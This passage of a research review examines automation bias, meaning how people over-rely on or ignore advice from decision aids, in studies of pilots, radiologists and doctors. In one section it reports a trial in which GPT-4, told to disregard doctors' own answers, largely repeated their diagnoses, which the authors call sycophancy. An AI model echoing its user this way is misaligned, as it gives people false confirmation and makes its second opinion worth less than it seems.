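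A breakdown also differs from wrong advice because a person whose aid has stopped working knows that they must take over, while a person given a wrong recommendation may not realize anything is wrong. The meta-analysis counted errors caused by wrong advice as signs of poor situation awareness (the user's grasp of what is going on) and combined them with other measures, such as direct questions to users. The average correlation between situation awareness and the degree of automation was −0.29, but only five of the 11 experiments that measured awareness found a loss, while four found no effect and two found an improvement. This is modest support for a general rule against recommendations.

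Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments like these can be used to predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems are fundamentally different from simple ones and essentially unpredictable. Some caution is justified, since all but four of the experiments in the meta-analysis used students. But the icing experiment used commercial pilots in a realistic simulator, so its result is harder to dismiss for cockpits. It is less clear how well the result applies to offices, where people usually have more than a few seconds to decide.

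### Putting the aid and the instruments side by side

If users follow wrong commands because they never consult the other evidence, a display could solve the problem by showing them that evidence. Skitka tested this in the last three studies of her NASA report. Students read about a situation in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, were told how reliable each source was, and chose which to follow. If people discount evidence because it doesn't come from a computer, they should still favour the computer when they can see both sources equally well, but if they just fail to look at the other evidence, the preference should disappear.

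The first scenario was based on the engine-fire experiment from 1992. A computer recommended turning off engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices, one for each combination of computer reliability (three levels), gauge reliability (three levels) and distance to the airport (near or far). The reliability levels were 50%, 80% and a top level that the report gives as 90% in some places and 99% in others. The other two scenarios concerned a car that might be overheating and a nuclear reactor that might need an emergency shutdown.

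Skitka scored each choice as +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges. Converted to percentages, the averages show almost no preference:

| Scenario | Students | Choices that followed the computer | Advice from the two sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 70 | 50.5% | Turn off engine 1 or turn off engine 2 |
| Car | 69 | 49.5% | Stop or keep driving |
| Nuclear reactor | 61 | 52% | Shut down or keep running |

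In the aircraft scenario, most students followed the source with the higher stated reliability, whether or not it was the computer. The distance to the airport made no difference. When the two sources were equally reliable, students leaned slightly towards the computer, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

So equal visibility removed the preference for the aid on average, but individual students still had preferences. In the aircraft scenario, the two most common scores correspond to following the computer on 12 of the 18 choices and on only six, and these two groups balanced each other in the average. In the reactor scenario, scores were spread about evenly from always following the gauges to always following the computer. A designer who looked only at the average would miss the people who still strongly favoured the aid.

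In the car and reactor scenarios, students also showed a bias: they tended to follow whichever source indicated a need for action. One source indicated a problem that required action and the other indicated that all was well, and Skitka varied which was which between students. With the reactor, students followed the computer in 68% of choices when it recommended a shutdown, but in only 31% when it reported no fault and the gauges indicated that a shutdown was needed.

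The strength of this bias depended on the risks. Students were more willing to stop the car in a safe neighbourhood than in a dangerous one, where the bias towards stopping disappeared. With the reactor, the bias was strongest when failing to shut it down could release radioactivity. Shutting down on weak evidence can be sensible if the alternative is a radiation leak, so not all of these choices were errors. But students in the safe neighbourhood tended to stop the car even when the less reliable source was the one reporting a problem.

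This matters for command displays because they usually recommend doing something. Some errors that researchers attribute to trust in a computer may instead come from a preference for action, which a human adviser or an old-fashioned gauge could also trigger. This preference can't explain the icing result in the same way, because those pilots mostly had to choose between two actions.

Skitka concluded that commission errors happen mainly because people fail to look, which she found encouraging because better displays could fix it. But her scenarios changed more than the visibility of the gauges. Students also knew how reliable each source was, had no other tasks, and answered questions to confirm they understood the disagreement. Any of these could have helped them avoid errors. The students also weren't dealing with a real engine fire.

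The life-support experiment suggests that people often miss an aid's error even when they look at the information that would reveal it. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to discover the error, and the other seven had skipped part of the check. The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace.

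A second experiment by Manzey and colleagues suggested that some people make commission errors because they look at the contradictory reading without taking it in, which the researchers compare to "looking but not seeing". This would be a third cause, besides the two that Skitka had considered.

The two sets of results may differ because of what each screen left the user to do. Skitka told her students that the gauges showed one engine was normal and the other was failing. The life-support students had to open tank levels, flow rates and graphs one at a time, each for ten seconds, and work out whether the readings fitted the diagnosis. If this explains the difference, a display that puts raw data beside the advice will help less than one that states the conflict outright, for example "the aid reports a leak, but the tank pressure is steady". The aid's designers would then have to interpret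 the data correctly too, and a wrong statement could also mislead people.

### Confidence displays and calibration

Skitka's students had another advantage over most users because they were given a reliability figure for each source. Users often have to infer reliability from experience, and Manzey and colleagues found that failures affected people's behaviour more than a record of correct advice did. An early failure could therefore make someone too wary of a good aid. Users who have not yet seen a failure have had no experience to warn them that the aid can be wrong.

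A pilot who knows that an icing aid is right 70% of the time still can't tell whether it is right on this approach. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a display that showed pilots an icing aid's current confidence and how that confidence had changed over time. With this continually updated information, pilots calibrated their trust in the aid better than they did with information about its overall reliability alone.

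Calibration has two meanings here. A user's trust is well calibrated if they rely on the aid as much as its accuracy warrants. An aid's confidence is well calibrated if the figures it displays match how often it is right. For example, it should be right in about 80% of the cases where it shows 80%. If users base their trust on the displayed figure and that figure is poorly calibrated, their trust will be poorly calibrated too.

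Good calibration alone doesn't make a confidence figure useful. Suppose an aid is right 70% of the time and the user alone is right 60%. If the aid shows 70% confidence in every case, it is perfectly calibrated, but the user can do no better than follow it every time.

Now suppose the aid shows 95% confidence in half the cases and 45% in the other half, and both figures are accurate. It is still right 70% of the time overall. But a user who is right 60% of the time in both halves can use the confidence figures to decide when to follow the aid. If they follow it in the first half and their own judgement in the second, they will be right in 77.5% of cases. The model in *Beyond Accuracy* relies on the same effect.

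If the aid showed 75% instead of 45% in the second half, the user would follow it there too and be back at 70%, the same as with no confidence display.

A badly calibrated figure can also leave people worse off than knowing only the aid's overall reliability, because they may skip checks they should make. Suppose that a check exposes 60% of errors, that accepting a wrong answer costs 100 and that a check costs 10. A user who knows only that the aid is right 70% of the time should check, because the check is worth 0.3 × 0.6 × 100 = 18. If the aid displays 95% for a case where its real chance of being right is 70%, the check appears to be worth only 3. The user skips it and loses 18 − 10 = 8 on average. This calculation leaves out the chance that checking leads the user to reject correct advice.

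Confidence figures that are too low also do harm, because a user who sees 55% when the aid's real accuracy is 95% may reject good advice or waste time checking it. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, people rejected most of the correct advice they disagreed with, and understated confidence would probably make that problem worse.

Skitka's aircraft scenario suggests that people would often act on an inaccurate reliability figure. Most students followed the source with the higher stated reliability, which was sensible because the experimenter had stipulated that the figures were true. If the experimenter had overstated the computer's reliability, the same rule would have led them to the worse source. An engineer who adds a confidence figure to a display therefore has to make sure that the figure is accurate in the conditions where people will use it.

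The icing system shows how difficult it can be to provide accurate confidence figures. Its neural network estimated how badly ice was affecting the aircraft, and in simulations the estimates were almost always very close. Bragg and colleagues attributed this mainly to an accurate model of the forces on the hinges of the control surfaces, and warned that the model might not be as accurate in practice. When they left out the hinge measurements, the estimates got noticeably worse, although large errors remained rare. They also found that long waves of rising and sinking air can slow an aircraft in much the same way as ice. Confidence figures derived from the original simulations could easily be too high for real flights.

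The same risk applies to AI systems that answer many kinds of question. A system's confidence might be well calibrated across all its answers but far too high for the questions a particular user asks. For example, it might be too low on common diseases and too high on rare ones, and the errors could cancel out in the average. A doctor who sees mostly rare diseases would then get confidence figures that were consistently too high.

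Readers can interpret words such as "probably" and "might" differently. One may take "probably" to mean 60% and another 85%, so two people can see the same answer and reasonably make different decisions about checking it. An evaluator can test the wording by counting how often answers with "probably" turn out to be right, but users need to know roughly what the result was before they can use the word to decide when to check. A number avoids this ambiguity, although it can make a poor estimate look more precise than it is.

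Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) argue in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* that people need to recalibrate their trust when an AI system's performance fluctuates or its recommendations conflict with other sources. A confidence figure can help users adjust to changing performance if it falls when performance does. It helps less when sources conflict, because an aid can show high confidence in a wrong recommendation. For example, a pilot who feels shaking that doesn't fit the aid's diagnosis has a reason to doubt it, whatever confidence figure is displayed.

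## When the advice appears: before or after the user's own judgement

An advice-first design shows the aid's output from the start, while an advice-second design holds it back until the user has given an answer. A pilot who has already decided that the ice is on the tailplane will notice if the aid's diagnosis puts it on the wings, but a pilot who reads the diagnosis first may never form a separate view to compare it with.

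Advice that appears before users form their own judgement can act as an anchor, a starting point that people move away from too little. It can narrow the options they consider, because someone who already has a workable plan has less reason to look for another. It can also change which data they look at, since checking an answer raises different questions from working one out. These effects save time when the advice is right.

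### The flight-planning experiment

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied these effects in 30 airline pilots who had to reroute flights around bad weather. The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. They used a program that displayed the current weather and a one-hour forecast on a map, and calculated the fuel and flight time for any route. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three designs:

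- sketching: the pilot drew a route from point to point, and the computer filled in details such as altitude and fuel
- on request: the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask the computer for the shortest route within them
- automatic: the pilot had all these tools, and the computer also proposed a route as soon as the case began

Every pilot worked through the same four cases while thinking aloud. The sketching group never received a recommended route, so comparing it with the automatic group shows the effect of early advice compared with no advice, but not compared with late advice.

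In Case 1, a line of thunderstorms blocked a flight from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago. All 30 pilots went north of the storms. Of the 20 who could get a route from the computer, 18 flew the route it proposed, which passed close to the storms. Only two of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes chose that route, and six stayed farther north.

The think-aloud records suggest that this happened because the sketching pilots had to zoom in on the place where the route turned past the storm to draw the next leg. They saw how close the route came to the storm, and some wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved farther than forecast. Most of the others looked at a complete route on the national map, saw that it cleared the storm and accepted it. Four sketching pilots worked out routes both north and south of the storm, and none of the other 20 did. Early advice had narrowed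 the pilots' search for routes, although it did no harm here because all the routes were reasonable.

In Case 2, the advice helped pilots choose the more efficient route. Pilots flying from Oakland to Joliet could pass a storm on either side, but the southern side had headwinds. Four of the ten pilots in the sketching group went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the wind map. Nine of the ten pilots in the on-request group went north, as did all ten in the automatic group.

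Layton and colleagues designed Case 3 so that the computer would give poor advice. Storms were scattered over a large area between Cheyenne and San Antonio, and the computer treated the forecast as certain. It proposed an eastern route that avoided all the forecast turbulence and precipitation by running between two severe thunderstorms. Storms in that region are volatile, and these two could have grown and merged. A western route was safer, and the computer would propose it if the pilot accepted light turbulence and precipitation.

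| Design | Chose the poor eastern route | Worked out more than one kind of route in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| On request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer NASA report by Smith, McCoy and colleagues on the same experiment, states that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". That is a strong claim to base on four pilots against one. If the designs made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 30% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The records of what the pilots said and did are better evidence than the count.

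In these records, nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out an alternative, more than in either of the other groups, which suggests that the group didn't accept the advice blindly. Several of them then rejected the western route only because the forecast for its last third included moderate turbulence at some altitudes. They went back to the computer's proposal without considering how uncertain the forecast was for the storms on either side of the proposed route. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

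In Case 3, pilots still explored when given advice, but they treated the advice as the default and held the alternative to a stricter standard. The advice had little effect on which displays they opened. All ten pilots in both the sketching and automatic groups looked at the radar, and five in each looked at the winds. The advice seems instead to have changed what they were trying to find out when they looked.

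Drawing a route by hand did not guarantee a good one. The sketching pilot who chose the eastern route picked the best next point at each step and never compared whole routes. He said afterwards that the western route was clearly better. Another went all the way around the storms to the east and used 24% more fuel than the western route required. Layton and colleagues concluded that "overreliance" is too shallow an explanation for such errors, and that keeping the person involved isn't enough to prevent them.

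In Case 4, which involved a single storm with few sensible ways around it, the design made little difference. Seven pilots in the automatic group chose the computer's northern route, compared with five in each of the other groups. Early advice probably matters most when there are too many options for a person to search unaided, which is also when it is most useful.

### Radiologists who see the AI first or second

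In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of timing directly. They gave 19 veterinary radiologists the same AI advice but varied when each one saw it. (This experiment is separate from the one on predicting rearrests that Guo and colleagues reanalysed.) Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and judged whether each of 33 possible findings was present. The advice showed the AI's confidence in each finding, with a red triangle beside those rated at 60% or higher. Eleven radiologists saw it from the start. The other eight saw it after recording provisional answers, which they could then revise.

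The radiologists who saw the AI's advice before making their own judgement agreed with it on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who saw it afterwards. The gap looks small because most findings were absent from most images, and nobody disputed their absence. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the advice first reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw it second.

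The flag's influence is clearer in findings near the 60% threshold. The advice-first group reported 20% of findings with a confidence of 55% to 59% and 48% of those at 60% to 65%, a rise of 28 percentage points. The advice-second group's rate also rose, from 25% to 40%. But these radiologists hardly ever changed an answer after seeing the flags, so most of their 15-point rise must reflect real differences between the findings. The 13-point difference between the two groups' rises is a rough estimate of the effect of showing the flag first.

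The effect of seeing the advice first depended on how urgent the finding was. For flagged findings that did not need urgent care, the advice-first group reported 76% and the advice-second group 65%. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more effort into the critical findings. They made this comparison after seeing the main results, so it needs confirmation.

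Neither order produced clearly better diagnoses. Accuracy was 91% with the AI first and 90% with it second, while the AI alone scored 94%. To see why, it helps to separate the cases by whether the AI was right. On the findings where radiologists usually agree, and where the correct answer is therefore most reliable, accuracy was:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | 96% | 62% |
| AI second | 94% | 66% |

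Seeing the AI's advice first made radiologists a little better when it was right and somewhat worse when it was wrong. These differences are uncertain because there were so few participants, but they are consistent with anchoring.

More surprisingly, the late advice had little effect. The advice-second group changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, and switched to the AI's answer in about 5% of the cases where the two disagreed. Each finding was either present or absent, so whenever a radiologist and the AI disagreed, exactly one was right. The final answers differed from the AI's on 11% of findings, and the AI was 4 percentage points more accurate. The AI alone must therefore have been right on about 7.5% of all findings, and the radiologist alone on about 3.5%. Switching to the AI's answer would have been correct in roughly two thirds of the disagreements that remained.

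That estimate counts the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists as the truth, and the researchers had chosen images on which those radiologists disagreed, so some of the stubbornness may have been justified. But the advice-second group often spent little time on the AI's output, and was less likely to want a colleague's opinion after disagreeing with it. After reporting a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they asked for a second opinion 9% of the time, compared with 22% in the advice-first group.

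### Cognitive forcing

Asking for an answer before showing the advice is one form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes the user think before accepting advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared it with two other forms in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replaced it with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave figures for flavour and carbohydrates as its explanation. On a quarter of the questions, it suggested replacing an ingredient that was not the main source of carbohydrates.

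Some participants had no AI. Others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, and one version of this design added a note whenever the AI was uncertain. The three forcing designs made people answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. Each participant tried two designs.

| Picked the right ingredient to remove | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong |
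|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%, but they still did far worse on questions where the AI was wrong than people with no AI. Forcing also did not significantly improve accuracy across all questions. Since overall accuracy hardly changed despite the gain when the AI was wrong, accuracy must have fallen when the AI was right. The averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67%.

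The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. A 30-second delay seemed to work about as well as having people record their own answer first, so it is hard to credit the benefit to recording an answer. People may have formed an answer while they waited, as expected, but the researchers did not record whether they did.

This experiment provides weaker evidence that people dislike cognitive forcing than its abstract suggests, though researchers often cite it for that finding. On a five-point scale, people rated their wish to use the system at 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without it, and their trust at 3.72 with forcing and 3.91 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. People did rate the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64), but no more difficult to work with. The claim of a trade-off rests mainly on correlations showing that people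 who trusted and liked a system more did worse when the AI was wrong. Those correlations would appear even if nobody disliked forcing, because people who trust an AI more tend to follow its mistakes.

The radiologists' ratings are better evidence that users dislike late advice. Those who saw the AI second found it useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the advice-first group, and rated it much lower for speeding up their work (2.5 against 4.2 out of 7). Yet both groups took about 190 seconds per image on average. Reviewing finished work may feel slow even when it takes no longer, or the late advice may have seemed pointless because the radiologists so rarely acted on it.

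Buçinca and colleagues also compared participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. On questions the AI got wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people with a high need for cognition, and from 3% to 6% among the rest, though the smaller rise was not statistically significant. The researchers warned that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups. But both groups improved similarly on the simpler task of picking the ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. The gap therefore appeared mainly in the second step, finding the best replacement, which was harder for everyone. The high-need group, which gained more overall, liked forcing less than the ordinary designs, while the other group rated them about the same.

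Other results are mixed. Fogliato and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which answering first slightly improved predictions, which it did not do in the rearrest experiment. *First Impressions* (2026), a paper on where to place AI summaries, cites work by Li and colleagues in which guided reflection reduced overreliance and made diabetes predictions more accurate. Other kinds of added steps can have less effect. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), adding feedback from other people barely changed reliance on either right or wrong suggestions.

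### A second opinion from a language model

With a conversational system, the user can discuss the advice as well as accept or reject it. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025; published in a journal in 2026 as *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*) tested giving advice before and after the user's own judgement, in a randomised trial with 70 doctors, almost all in internal medicine. The doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour, with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. The trial ran in December 2024 and January 2025, when GPT-4 was already an old model.

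In the advice-first group, 27 doctors gave the case to the AI before working out their own answer. In the advice-second group, 43 doctors first answered using ordinary resources such as PubMed and Google, then gave the AI the case and their answer. The AI compared its analysis with theirs, listing points of agreement and disagreement and commenting on each diagnosis. Doctors in the advice-first group could ask for the same comparison. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

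| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary resources only | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which appears to be the median rounded up.)

Overall scores differed by 3 points (95% confidence interval about −2 to 8) between the group that saw the advice first and the group that made their own judgement first. This doesn't show that the two orders are equivalent, because the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about 10 points. The advice-first group scored about 9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that matter most for treatment.

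The 75% baseline comes from the advice-second group's own first answers. Some of that group's improvement could therefore come from looking at the case a second time, since no group reviewed its answers without the AI. After doctors in this group consulted the AI, their score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

These doctors were much more willing to change their answers than the radiologists were. Fourteen of the 43 did not discuss the case with the AI beyond the required steps, yet all 14 changed something after reading its analysis. The comparison table may have helped, because it presented each disagreement as a specific point to settle, while the radiologists had to go back through a list of 33 findings. But the tasks differed in many other ways. The radiologists were specialists reading images in their own field, and they gave yes-or-no answers, while these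 doctors wrote longer answers with many parts to revise.

When doctors answered first, their answers also influenced the AI's analysis, a problem that doesn't arise with an X-ray classifier. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's own in 48% of cases where the doctor answered first, compared with 3% where the AI's advice came first. The researchers had instructed the model to disregard the doctor's answer. Everett and colleagues link the effect to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users.

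Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice protects their judgement from its influence, but their answer can influence the AI's output if the system receives it first. A doctor may then take a second opinion that partly repeats their own as confirmation, which makes that opinion worth less than it seems. A designer could avoid this by having the system analyse the case before it receives the user's answer, then compare the two in a separate step.

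The trial provides little evidence about protecting users from bad advice. The AI was good at these cases, and the researchers did not plant errors in its advice or report scores separately for cases it got wrong. An advice-first design should look good under those conditions, because the main risk was that users would not follow good advice.

### When answering first is worth it

The main argument for having users answer before they see the advice is that people rarely abandon a correct answer they have already given. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on timed emergency medical decisions, participants who had answered correctly before seeing a wrong recommendation kept their answer in 29 of 31 cases.

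The same firmness can also make people keep wrong answers. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that a person who answers first becomes anchored to their own prediction instead of the AI's, and must then make sense of the AI's output by working backwards from its conclusion. The paper reports no experiment, but the radiologists behaved much as its argument implies. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) notes that people often discount advice more heavily the further it lies from their first judgement. If that judgement is badly wrong, good advice will be far from it, so people may resist advice most when they need it most. The paper also cites an exception, in which clinicians moved towards an algorithm's estimates even when they strongly disagreed at first.

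*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the standard laboratory procedure for studying reliance: participants make a prediction, see the AI's advice, and then make a final decision. Researchers need this procedure for measures such as the weight of advice, but it is itself a form of cognitive forcing. Experiments that use it may therefore exaggerate how reluctant people are to take advice, and understate how readily they follow wrong advice in workplaces where the advice is on the screen from the start. This could explain some of the reluctance in the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed.

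Leaving time aside, whether answering first improves decisions overall depends on how often the aid is wrong. The break-even point can be calculated as it was for Skitka's aid. For the radiologists' clearest findings, accuracy with the AI second was 4 points higher when the AI was wrong and 2 points lower when it was right, so showing it second would help if it were wrong more than a third of the time. In the meal experiment, which combined three kinds of forcing, accuracy was 19 points higher when the AI was wrong and about 5 points lower when it was right, so the threshold is roughly 20%. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that always asking for an answer first will slightly reduce accuracy if the aid is right 95% of the time.

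Counting errors this way treats them all as equally serious, but their consequences differed in the flight-planning experiment. Pilots without advice wasted some fuel in Case 2, while those who took the computer's advice in Case 3 would have flown between two severe thunderstorms. If following wrong advice is five times as harmful as missing right advice, the radiologists' threshold falls from 33% to 9%.

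It is unclear how much longer decisions take when the advice comes later. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment added time, but answering first did not slow the radiologists on average. In the doctors' trial, it added about a minute to a ten-minute case, a difference that could have been due to chance. When Everett and colleagues left out six doctors who had not followed the instructions, all of them in the advice-second group, the difference rose to about a minute and a half and became statistically significant. Even a short delay may be too long in an emergency.

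Because of these drawbacks, it makes sense to ask for a first answer only when it is likely to help. Buçinca and colleagues propose using the AI's uncertainty and what is known about the user to choose the small fraction of cases where cognitive forcing would improve the decision most. This depends on the AI's confidence being well calibrated, because confident mistakes would not trigger the extra step. Fogliato and colleagues suggest keeping the advice-first design but asking radiologists to write down their reasons when they disagree with a confident AI about a critical finding. That would make them think harder about rejecting the advice, but would do nothing to stop them from accepting a confident mistake.

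Another option is to give early help without settling on one answer. Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer could display the best route on each side of a storm and leave the pilot to compare them. The pilot would still benefit from the computer's search, but would have to look at the weather to choose. Layton and colleagues had not tested this design, and they warned that pilots might fixate on the displayed routes and overlook a better one, or fail to notice that one was poor. Holmberg and colleagues describe a similar approach called evaluative AI, in which the system presents evidence for and against several hypotheses without recommending any.

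## Who decides, who monitors and who is held accountable

The pilots in the flight-planning experiment all had the same job, choosing a route, but people who use the same aid at work often have different jobs. Apart from expertise, their roles can differ in the task (making the decision or monitoring a system that does most of the work), the authority to overrule the system or a colleague who is following it, and accountability for the result. A person can have one of these without the others. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches. They were held accountable for the shortfalls that the system reported, but they had no power to correct the software. People who believed the system's figures accepted that hundreds of branch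 managers had turned to theft rather than doubt the computer.

### Pilots and dispatchers

In *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993) repeated the pilots' experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, using the same program and procedure. Dispatchers plan flights from the ground and share control of each flight with its captain. The flight-planning task is close to their everyday work, because in bad weather they compare several sources of weather information with a computer-generated route, and choose another route if the most fuel-efficient one runs into a storm.

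Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, reported on the dispatchers and the 30 pilots together. They again concluded that early advice can influence people's decisions. Designers usually leave the final decision to a person as a safeguard, because they can't foresee every situation. All 57 participants had the final decision, but Smith, McCoy and Layton also concluded that how well this safeguard worked depended on what the computer did before the person decided.

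Early advice influenced dispatchers as well as pilots, so the effect is less likely to come from some peculiarity of pilots. But comparing the two samples can't show how a person's role affects their decisions, because pilots and dispatchers also differ in training, experience and the kind of person who takes the job. The experiment also gave both groups the same task and the same authority, and neither group was accountable for a real flight.

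The samples are also so small that they could reveal only the largest differences between the occupations. Four of the ten pilots who received automatic advice chose the poor route in Case 3. If nine dispatchers used that design, the difference would have been statistically significant only if all nine had chosen the poor route. It would not have been significant even if none of them had.

A better test of how role affects decisions would use people from one occupation and assign their roles at random. In a study of dispatchers, for example, half could plan routes with the computer's help, and the other half could approve or reject routes that a colleague had planned with it.

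### A second crew member and a reminder to check

Many workplaces rely on a second person to catch what the first one misses. Skitka tested this in the second study of her NASA report, with the flight simulator from the first. Of 144 students, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. Over four flights, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. As before, the students knew that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

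Skitka chose at random which member of each pair would be the pilot. The pilot handled the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped monitor the gauges and map, and worked through 75 multiplication problems that stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Skitka told both students that they were responsible for monitoring, but a co-pilot who noticed an error could correct it only by telling the pilot.

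For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every instruction from the aid. The crews also received one of three kinds of training:

| Training | What Skitka told the students | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | They could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| Verification | They must check every instruction | 3.31 |
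| Automation bias | They must check every instruction; people rely too much on such aids and make omission and commission errors, which they can avoid by checking instructions and by monitoring without a prompt | 2.59 |

The second crew member and the "Verify" prompt had no significant effect on either kind of error. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. A parallel study at NASA with two-person crews of professional pilots also found automation bias, but included no lone pilots for comparison.

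The result for omission errors is informative because two people who monitor independently should miss far fewer events than one. If each student in a pair had been as likely to miss an event as a student flying alone, and the two had missed events independently, the overall average of 1.85 would imply about 2.6 missed events for lone students and about 1.1 for pairs. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment would very probably have detected a difference that large, but it could easily have overlooked a small benefit of a second person.

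One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share a task. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people had to spot brief flashes on a screen, and those in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone. But her co-pilots also had arithmetic to do, which would have taken their attention off the gauges whether or not they were loafing. A co-pilot whose only task was monitoring might have been more useful.

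The prompt's failure is easier to explain. It appeared with both right and wrong instructions, so it didn't help students decide which ones to check. When an event was unannounced, there was no instruction, so the prompt didn't appear.

### Can training reduce automation bias?

Skitka concluded that teaching students about the errors reduced commission errors and that merely ordering them to verify did not. Her figures support a more cautious conclusion, because the students who learned about automation bias were also ordered to check every instruction. They made 1.25 fewer errors than students with normal training, but that difference reflects both the teaching and the order. They made 0.72 fewer errors than students who were only given the order, which is a fairer comparison for the teaching.

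Skitka reports both differences as significant, but her averages and standard deviations don't support this. If each training group had 32 crews, as the design implies, the test statistic for the effect of training should be about 3.8, not the reported 12.80. At 3.8, the difference from normal training is still significant, but the difference from the verification group is not. The 0.53-error gap between the verification and normal groups could also be due to chance. The experiment therefore provides fair evidence that the full package helps, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from learning about the errors rather than from the order to check.

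None of the training reduced omission errors, even though the automation-bias training warned students to keep monitoring when the aid was silent. A wrong instruction at least gives users a moment at which to check, but to catch an event the aid doesn't announce, they have to keep looking at gauges that are nearly always normal. Knowing about omission errors doesn't make this constant monitoring any easier.

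Parasuraman and Manzey's claim that training can't prevent automation bias fits these results if "prevent" means "eliminate". The best-trained students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions just after learning about this exact mistake. But the claim is too strong if it means that training makes no difference, because these students followed about a third fewer wrong instructions than students with normal training. Skitka tested them in the same session as their training, so her results don't show how long the improvement would last at work.

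### Does accountability make people check?

*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) distinguishes responsibility from accountability, though people often use the words interchangeably. A responsibility is an obligation set in advance, while accountability is being prepared to explain one's actions. A nurse is responsible for giving the right drug, and is accountable if someone will ask why a patient received the wrong one.

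Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that accountability could erode if a computer diminishes users' sense of moral agency. Skitka's first study found results consistent with this. Students who agreed more strongly that their automated aid let them "off-load responsibility" for events tended to make more errors when it failed. The correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. However, the students answered after the flights, so some may have been describing how they had behaved rather than an attitude that caused the behaviour.

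Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, studied accountability in students and commercial pilots. In both groups, people who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it and made fewer errors. But imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect on their performance. The link with felt accountability emerged only when the researchers analysed the results afterwards.

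Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, in which case telling other pilots that they are accountable won't change much. Professional pilots may also already feel accountable for their flying, so being held accountable by an experimenter would add little. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) has a title that implies accountability itself reduces the bias, but the result in its abstract is also about people who perceived themselves as accountable.

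The pilots' accounts of their decisions were also unreliable. They tended to remember seeing cues that they would have expected but that had not been there. This is a problem for employers who rely on interviews after an error to hold people accountable, because a pilot may sincerely but wrongly report having checked the evidence. A log of which displays the pilot opened would help correct such reports.

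In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick did find less automation bias among students who were made accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins cites this experiment and a 2017 one by Shah and Bliss, which also found benefits, as the only published studies he could find on accountability in work with automation. He missed the pilots' experiment, so his summary of the evidence is a little too favourable.

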